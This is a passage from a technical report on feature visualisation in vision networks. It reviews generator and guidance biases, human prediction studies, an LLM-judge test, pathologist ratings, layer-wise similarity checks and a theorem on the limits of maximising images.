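Bordes and colleagues also tried a *deep image prior*, an untrained generator network fitted to one embedding at a time. Its structure favours image-like results, but it has not learned from photographs what dogs or lawns look like, which removes one source of bias. However, its images were of lower quality than RCDM's and made it harder to see that the network trained with labels ignored the background.

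Switching to a generator with a narrow range has a similar drawback. Zhou and colleagues ran a test with a diffusion model trained only on faces and conclude that the images have to be interpreted relative to the chosen generator. If a tennis ball disappears from the images with such a generator, its absence is not evidence about the unit.

Images from different generators can also differ because the unit responds to several things. For one DINOv3 neuron, Zhou and colleagues found that EnergyDPS, DiffExplainer and MACO produced drastically different images, many of them little more than textures. The four photographs that activated the neuron most also varied. The team interprets these results as a sign of superposition. Generating several images with each generator can help identify the cause. If each generator repeatedly produces its own kind of object, the generators are a likely cause.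 If the same mixture appears with both, the unit probably responds to more than one thing.

### Removing text and class guidance

Many methods add a prompt, a class score or a reference image to the search. These additions make the pictures clearer but also partly determine what they show. For example, the images that Pennisi and colleagues made with the prefix "A texture of" are evidence about which textures a classifier favours. They can't show that it favours textures over shapes, because the prompt specified textures.

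Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of such guidance directly. They used EnergyDPS on one SAE feature and added a second objective, f, which measures how well CLIP matches the image with a long prompt about a great white shark:

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x) + ηf(x))

They then compared images with similar activations but increasingly close matches to the prompt:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
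|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of the feature | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 | 16.1 |
| Match with the prompt | 4.2 | 10.1 | 31.3 | 40.8 |

The content of the images changed greatly, although the activation changed by less than two. When a reference picture replaced the text, the images came to resemble it while the activation again stayed about the same. A high activation therefore doesn't show that the unit determined the subject of the picture.

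Zhou and colleagues also prove that this distortion is unavoidable once the required match with the prompt is higher than the unit's own images would reach on average. If the match varies among those images like a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, raising its average to r moves the distribution by a KL divergence of at least

(r − μ)² / (2σ²)

An increase of two standard deviations carries a penalty of at least 2, and one of four carries a penalty of at least 8. Mild guidance towards something the unit's images already show is therefore fairly harmless, but a prompt for an unrelated subject can dominate the image.

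The guided images may still show what the feature responds to. If that is a curve, a shark can contain it as well as anything else can. Prompts for several unrelated subjects could even be useful, because whatever the resulting images have in common may be what the unit responds to. Zhou and colleagues accept text guidance when the aim is to explain a particular task, such as finding misleading features for a class. Starting without guidance is safer when studying a hidden unit. Removing it requires no retraining, so this is possible even for someone without the resources for the other controls.

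Switching off the unit's own guidance also shows what the generator draws by default. For a feature that seems to respond to heart shapes, Zhou and colleagues compared sets of 2,000 images with and without guidance, using KID, a measure of distance between sets of images. Two unguided sets were 0.32 apart. Guided sets with average activations of 6.2, 10.3 and 16.2 were 29.7, 49.5 and 64.7 from the unguided set. The feature clearly affected the images, but the distance doesn't show which of the changes were needed to activate it.

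A baseline drawn from unguided images should include only those that show the object the unit responds to. For example, grass may be rare in the generator's images overall but appear in 95% of those with a lawn mower. The baseline for grass in a mower unit's images would then be 95%.

### Realistic images can still be adversarial

A generator removes most of the noise that plain pixel searches produce, but it doesn't correct the probed network's mistakes. Classifiers get some ordinary photographs wrong, and a generator can make images with the same misleading properties. Because the search maximises activation, it tends to find these images.

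Suppose 10,000 realistic images all lack the pattern that normally activates a unit, and the unit's activation varies across them in a bell curve for unrelated reasons. The highest activation will typically be almost four standard deviations above the average. A search that follows the gradient can reach even higher activations because it doesn't rely on chance. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Transfer Attack* that searching a generator's latent space can produce smooth image changes, rather than visible noise, that mislead classifiers, including ones not used in the search.

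A conditional generator can also turn an adversarial embedding into a convincing picture. RCDM generated a lion from the embedding of a dog photograph with a faint pattern added. The lion fairly represented that embedding, but a user could not tell from it that the original was an altered photograph of a dog. A pixel search at least produces noise, which is a sign that something may be wrong.

### Hidden units and shared habits

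Hidden units are harder to check than class outputs. Retraining a network on altered photographs leaves its class labels unchanged, but unit 55 in a hidden layer may then respond to something completely different. ProbeGAN is also designed for classes, and it is unclear which photographs to remove for a unit whose preference is unknown. For hidden units, a user mostly has to rely on untrained copies, different generators and searches without added guidance.

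The network and the generator may also have learned the same association from the same photographs. If grass becomes less common with a balanced generator, the original generator was adding some of it, but the unit may respond to grass as well. If every available generator draws feathers only on birds, a feather detector and a bird detector can produce the same pictures under all of these controls. Telling them apart requires showing the network feathers without a bird and a bird without visible feathers, and measuring the unit's activation for each.

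## Testing whether the images predict the network's behaviour

If an image explains what a unit responds to, people who have studied it should be better at predicting the unit's response to new photographs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, defines the usefulness of an explanation this way:

utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

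The second term matters because people can often guess well with no explanation at all.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran such a test on hidden units of GoogLeNet. Participants looked at two new photographs, one from each end of a channel's activation range, and chose the one they thought activated the channel more. In two of the three conditions, they first saw nine reference images that strongly activated the channel and nine that activated it very weakly. These were photographs in one condition and synthetic images made with the 2017 recipe from *Feature Visualization* in the other. The third condition had no reference images.

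The ten participants were right 82 ± 4% of the time with synthetic images and 92 ± 2% with photographs (margins are two standard errors). Without reference images, they were right close to 50% of the time, so the utility was roughly 32 points for synthetic images and 42 for photographs. Their correct answers were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images.

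Photographs were more helpful in most layers, and also for channels that *Feature Visualization* had presented as especially easy to interpret. Accuracy was slightly higher for those channels than for randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not significant.

A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number of reference images:

| Reference images | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
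| One strongly activating image | about 65% | 73% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72% | 91% |

The last row shows a repeat of the first experiment. The result for photographs hardly changed, but the result for synthetic images fell by ten percentage points, so the 82% is less certain than its margin suggests. People who knew about neural networks did no better than others. Papers often illustrate a unit with a single synthetic image, but people shown only one did little better than guessing.

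One objection is that the test unfairly favours photographs, because its questions are also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural images. But the test also gives synthetic images little chance to show their supposed strength, which is separating what causes a unit to respond from what merely appears alongside it. Someone who wrongly believes that a lawn mower unit detects grass will still choose the right photograph if it shows a mower on a lawn and the other shows a kitchen.

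### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a test of that strength. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of it with a plain square 90 pixels wide. They tried every position and kept the copies with the highest and lowest activation. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Anyone who knows that the unit detects the mower should choose the copy in which the square covers only grass.

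Each of five groups of 50 crowd workers saw a different kind of reference image:

- synthetic images
- photographs
- five photographs and four synthetic images
- photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch
- no reference images

Accuracy was 67 ± 4% with synthetic images, between 66% and 67% with the other three kinds of reference image, and 60 ± 3% with no reference images. Synthetic images therefore raised accuracy by about seven points but had no advantage over photographs, and mixing the two gave no further improvement.

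Simple rules that ignore the unit did almost as well. Always choosing the copy that left more of the main object visible would have been right 63% of the time, as would always choosing the copy whose square covered the less varied area. Two of the researchers also did the task and were only one to six points more accurate than the crowd workers, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores.

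A square of fixed size is imprecise, since it may cover both the mower's blades and much of the grass around them. People also tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation, so a more precise test might reveal a benefit that did not show up here. Still, this test should have been the most favourable one for synthetic images.

Images from newer methods have done somewhat better. In the similar task that Fel and colleagues used for class outputs, people were more likely to answer correctly with MACO images than with images from the 2017 recipe, which gave no significant benefit. Other studies of newer methods rely partly or wholly on ratings. Görgün and colleagues studied VITAL with 58 volunteers, and four people rated EnergyDPS. Rating an image's clarity doesn't measure whether the image helps anyone predict an activation.

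### Nine networks and harder pairs

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether networks larger than GoogLeNet have units that are easier to understand. They repeated the choice between two photographs with nine networks. The largest, a ConvNeXt, had 89 million parameters, compared with GoogLeNet's 6.8 million. They picked 84 units at random from each network and had 30 people judge each unit. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all their quality checks.

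People were right about 80% of the time when the reference images were photographs, and their accuracy varied little between networks. They did worse with synthetic images on every network where the researchers compared the two. Neither a larger network nor more training data made the units easier to understand. Synthetic images helped more for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one, as expected, since the adversarially trained network's images look clearer, but photographs still helped far more.

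Some of the poor results may be due to the recipe for generating the images, which earlier researchers had tuned for GoogLeNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel adjusted the number of steps and the diversity term so that the images for different networks reached comparable activations, but they could not revisit every setting. Vision transformers had no generally accepted recipe, and they rejected the one published method because one of its steps seemed hard to justify. The recipe can't be the whole explanation, because photographs also outperformed the generated images on GoogLeNet.

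The two photographs in each pair had come from the extreme ends of a unit's range. For two of the networks, the researchers also used slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile. In a collection of 50,000 photographs, 500 would activate the unit more than one at the 99th percentile. With these less extreme photographs, accuracy fell almost to 50% for synthetic images and also dropped sharply for photographs.

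One possible explanation is that the less extreme photographs activate a unit for a different reason. The researchers looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations, which could have been a sign of this, but found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. This is only indirect evidence against the explanation, because two kinds of image can produce overlapping ranges of activation. In either case, people learned little from the reference images about how the unit responds to photographs other than those that activate it most.

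### Guessing by elimination

Accuracy in these tests also depends on the layout. People see images that activate the unit weakly, so they can rule out one of the two options without knowing what the unit detects. For example, if the weakly activating images include corn and one option shows corn, the other option is the better guess.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports a control for this, in which researchers replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking (about 25,000th out of 50,000), which contain almost no information about the unit. People should then have been right half the time, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

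In the 2023 study, the same two networks had scored 83% and 80%. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for the ResNet and about 26 for the transformer, which reverses their order. The 2020 experiment probably overestimated how useful the images were for the same reason. Its condition without reference images also removed the weakly activating ones, so its baseline of about 50% did not account for what people could achieve by elimination.

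The researchers then designed two tasks without a wrong option to eliminate. In one, people clicked on the part of a new photograph where they thought an SAE feature was active. The score compares the click with a heatmap of how much each pixel matters to the feature. If the clicked pixel has a higher value than a fraction p of the pixels, and the average value is higher than a fraction p_μ of them, a click above the average scores

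s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ)

For example, p = 0.85 and p_μ = 0.7 give a score of 0.75. A pixel with an average value scores 0.5, no matter how widely the feature's activity spreads across the picture.

In the other task, people described the feature in their own words. The researchers measured how similar people's descriptions were and asked how confident each person felt. The table covers the 377 participants who passed the quality checks, and its clicking scores are multiplied by 100.

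| Network | Clicking score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained with class labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained with class labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People felt most confident about DINOv2, even though they had the lowest clicking score and agreed least on that network. People's confidence that they understand a feature is therefore poor evidence that they do. They tended to score higher on both tasks for networks whose features were active in small areas of the image, perhaps because a small area gives people something definite to look for.

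Each participant saw a MACO image, nine photographs and their heatmaps together, so the scores can't be used to tell how much the MACO image contributed. Measuring its contribution would require a second group that saw everything except the MACO image.

### An AI model as the judge

Tests on people are slow. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 participants studied five photographs that strongly activated an SAE feature, then graded the feature's activation in new photographs as low, medium or high. Grading is harder than choosing between two options, and participants took 25 minutes on average to cover two features.

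Gu and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.6-Terra as the judge instead, which let them test 1,000 SAE features for each combination of dataset and encoder. For each feature, they chose five pairs of photographs whose embeddings were similar but whose activations of that feature were very different. This makes it harder to succeed by recognising the general subject. The judge's accuracy with DINOv3 depended on the evidence it received:

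| Evidence about the feature | Photographs of cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Strongly activating photographs | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Strongly activating photographs and reconstructions | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Strongly and weakly activating photographs | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All photographs and reconstructions | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The reconstructions are edited versions of photographs, not products of activation maximisation. On cars, adding them to the strongly activating photographs raised accuracy by 1.0 point, while adding weakly activating photographs raised it by 5.8. Elimination may account for some of the larger gain. On ImageNet, the reconstructions lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when used without weakly activating photographs.

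The written descriptions did worst on cars, although the same language model had produced them from the strongly activating photographs. A short description evidently loses much of what those photographs contain. This loss also matters for synthetic images, which researchers often summarise in a word or two. But the evidence that helps a language model may differ from the evidence that helps a person, so the test complements human studies but can't replace them.

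### What pathologists recognise

Pathologists are trained to notice fine differences in tissue, so they might learn more from synthetic images than crowd workers do. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) examined classifiers of microscope images built on UNI, a vision transformer trained on pathology slides. They generated synthetic images by gradient ascent on Fourier coordinates, maximising the logit for each class. Four pathologists then assigned a class to each synthetic image and to real scans.

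The researchers measured agreement between the pathologists with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of pairs of judgements that agree, and P_e is the share that would agree by chance. For nine types of colorectal tissue, κ was 0.75 for the scans and 0.31 for the synthetic images. If all nine labels were equally common, P_e would be 0.11, and about 78% of pairs would have agreed for the scans and about 39% for the synthetic images.

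Pathologists could often still recognise fat, lymphocytes (a kind of white blood cell), normal mucosa and tumour tissue in the synthetic images. They had more trouble telling smooth muscle from the connective tissue around a tumour. Both stain pink and contain elongated cells, and Gustav and colleagues suggest that the ambiguity reflects a real similarity. That may explain why these two classes were harder than others, but not why agreement on the same nine classes was so much lower for synthetic images than for scans. The synthetic images must also have lost or distorted something that pathologists rely on.

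They also made activation atlases, in which each image matches an average of many real activations. For the colorectal tissues, κ was 0.58, much higher than for the images that maximised a logit. This fits the view that extreme activations produce less natural images, although the atlas images also showed a different set of targets. In the cancer atlases, κ ranged from 0.82 for a few broad groups to 0.11 for the finest distinctions among eleven cancer types.

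High agreement among the pathologists doesn't establish that they were right about the network. Four people can all recognise fat in an image even if the classifier mainly uses the pale colour. The pathologists also didn't have to predict how the classifier would respond to a new slide, so the study tests whether they could recognise what the images show, rather than whether the images are useful. Gustav and colleagues describe the images as exploratory summaries of learned patterns rather than causal explanations.

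### Comparing activations layer by layer

A test can also leave people out and examine how the network processes the images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, reasoned that if a synthetic cat shows how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do, including units in earlier layers. They checked this for GoogLeNet, with images that the 2017 recipe had produced for its class outputs:

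1. Run photographs of many classes through the network and record all the activations in one layer.
2. Do the same with the synthetic images for those classes.
3. Compute the average similarity between two photographs of the same class, r_same, and between photographs of different classes, r_diff.
4. Compute the average similarity between a synthetic image and photographs of its own class, r_syn.
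5. Convert the result to a common scale, and repeat for the other layers.

They measured similarity with Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of the activations from weakest to strongest. Two other measures gave the same results. The common scale is

s = (r_syn − r_diff)/(r_same − r_diff)

A score of 1 means a synthetic cat is as similar to photographs of cats as those photographs are to one another, and a score of 0 means it is no more similar to them than photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas are. Suppose the activations in some layer have a correlation of 0.5 for two photographs of cats, 0.3 for a cat and an aeroplane, and 0.32 for the synthetic cat and a real one. The score is then (0.32 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1. The correlations have to be converted in this way because even unrelated photographs have somewhat similar activations, and how similar they are varies between layers.

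The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, then rose in the last third. Some of that rise is expected, because the search works directly on the output and the last layers are closest to it.

Low scores in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a synthetic image can have unusual colours and edges and still show a cat. Low scores in the middle layers are a more serious problem. *Feature Visualization* describes units there as responding to parts of objects, so a good picture of a cat should activate the units for cat parts. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the synthetic images don't explain how the network processes natural ones.

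But the check may also penalise an image for leaving out irrelevant content. Photographs of aeroplanes usually include sky, so part of their similarity comes from units that respond to sky. If the aeroplane output did not depend on those units, a faithful synthetic image could omit the sky and score lower as a result. Comparing the synthetic image with photographs of aeroplanes on varied backgrounds would reduce this problem.

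An image can also score well for the wrong reason. VITAL directly matches the activations of photographs in several layers, so it should do well on this check even if it copies grass that the unit ignores. An ordinary photograph of a lawn mower on grass would score about 1 without showing whether the unit responds to the mower or the grass. Geirhos and colleagues accept that passing the check is necessary but not sufficient, and they recommend it for every new visualisation method.

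### What the highest and lowest points leave open

Better images might pass the check, but Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit that applies even to a perfect search. Knowing which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, is not enough to determine how the unit responds to any other image.

The drawing shows two units whose input is a single number x between 0 and 1. Unit f computes x⁴ and unit g computes 1 − (1 − x)⁴. An asterisk marks a point they share.

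```
activation
1.0 |                 g  g  g  g  g  *
0.8 |           g  g
0.6 |        g                    f
0.4 |     g                    f
0.2 |                    f  f
0.0 |  *  f  f  f  f  f
    +----------------------------------
       0             0.5             1
                   input x
```

Both units have their lowest activation, 0, at x = 0 and their highest, 1, at x = 1, so a perfect visualisation would be identical for both. But at x = 0.5, f is 0.06 and g is 0.94. Someone who has seen only the two extremes can't tell whether a unit's activation at the midpoint is near the top or bottom of its range.

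The theorem turns this into a general statement. Let D be any rule that uses the four facts to predict the activation for every input. Whatever the rule, there is a unit with the same four facts for which its largest error is at least

(f_max − f_min)/2

Always guessing the middle of the range, without looking at the images, guarantees an error no larger than this. The theorem covers neural networks in general, including those trained to minimise their error on data. A second theorem extends the result to the easier question of whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

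Even when we know that a unit computes a weighted sum, the images that maximise and minimise its activation may not be enough to predict its response to other inputs. Suppose one unit computes 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ from two pixels and another computes 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂, with pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). For both units, two white pixels give the maximum of 1 and two black pixels give the minimum of 0. But when the first pixel is white and the second is black, the activations are 0.9 and 0.1. The fixed-norm constraint that Erhan and colleagues used in 2009 would distinguish these units, because the best input is then proportional to the weights. This works only if we already know that the unit computes a weighted sum.

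Knowing a limit on how fast a unit's activation changes can also help. Suppose a unit has one input, x, and its activation never changes more than 1.2 times as fast as x. If the activation is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, it must be between 0.4 and 0.6 at x = 0.5. For image networks, this kind of limit is usually too loose to be useful, because tiny adversarial changes to the pixels can greatly change an activation and most photographs are far from both extreme images.

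The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee that the images reveal a unit's behaviour. But it describes the worst case among all units that share the same extremes, and a particular trained unit may be nothing like that. It also assumes that the four facts are the only evidence. A researcher who suspects that a unit behaves like f can measure its activation at x = 0.5 and rule out g. Similarly, 200 photographs of mowers with and without grass can provide good evidence about how a unit responds to such photographs, even though they don't establish how it responds to every possible image.

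Photographs have the same limit, because we can't infer a unit's other activations from a finite set of measured ones unless we know something more about the unit. Photographs helped more in the tests on people, probably because they resembled the images that people had to judge.

### Exploration and confirmation

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images for exploration but not confirmation, and always alongside other evidence, such as dataset photographs. They also show that someone who controls a network can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing how it behaves on photographs, so the images are not a reliable way to audit a model that somebody else trained.

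In exploration, the images suggest what a unit might respond to. Confirmation requires a test that could prove the suggestion wrong. For the candle unit from the beginning of this report, it could go as follows:

1. Look at several synthetic images and the photographs that activate the unit most, and write down a guess, such as "the unit responds to flames".
2. Think of other explanations that fit the same images, such as wax, darkness or birthday cake.
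3. Collect photographs that separate these explanations, including campfires, unlit candles, dark rooms and cakes without candles. Do this before measuring any activations.
4. Run the photographs through the network and compare the activations. If unlit candles activate the unit as strongly as lit ones, the guess is wrong.

The captioning network whose caption mentioned a bird on an empty branch illustrates both stages. Synthetic images without birds suggested this error, and editing the bird out of a real photograph confirmed it. A second synthetic image made in the same way would have been much weaker confirmation, because it could have contained the same artefact.

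This division of labour is also the best defence of the method against the tests on people. Those tests measure average accuracy over many units, while an exploratory tool can be worthwhile if it occasionally reveals something nobody had thought to look for. Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that their task doesn't measure how helpful the images are for other purposes, such as comparing networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a measure for debugging, which is how much more often people fix a model's errors with an explanation than without one. An image that exposes a single serious error could be valuable by that measure even if it rarely helps anyone choose between two photographs.

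Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualisations useful for analysing what a network represents. Fel and colleagues present MACO as a supplement to other methods, and add that synthetic images can counter confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only what fits one's expectations. Photographs encourage this bias because they contain many familiar objects, any of which might seem to be the explanation. However, there is little evidence that combining synthetic images with photographs improves predictions. In the 2021 experiment, the mixed set did no better than photographs alone.

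The strongest evidence for the method comes from neuroscience, such as the brain-scanner tests in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*. These results confirm that the synthetic images contain something the brain region responds to. To find out which part of an image causes the response, researchers would still have to change the parts separately and measure the response again.
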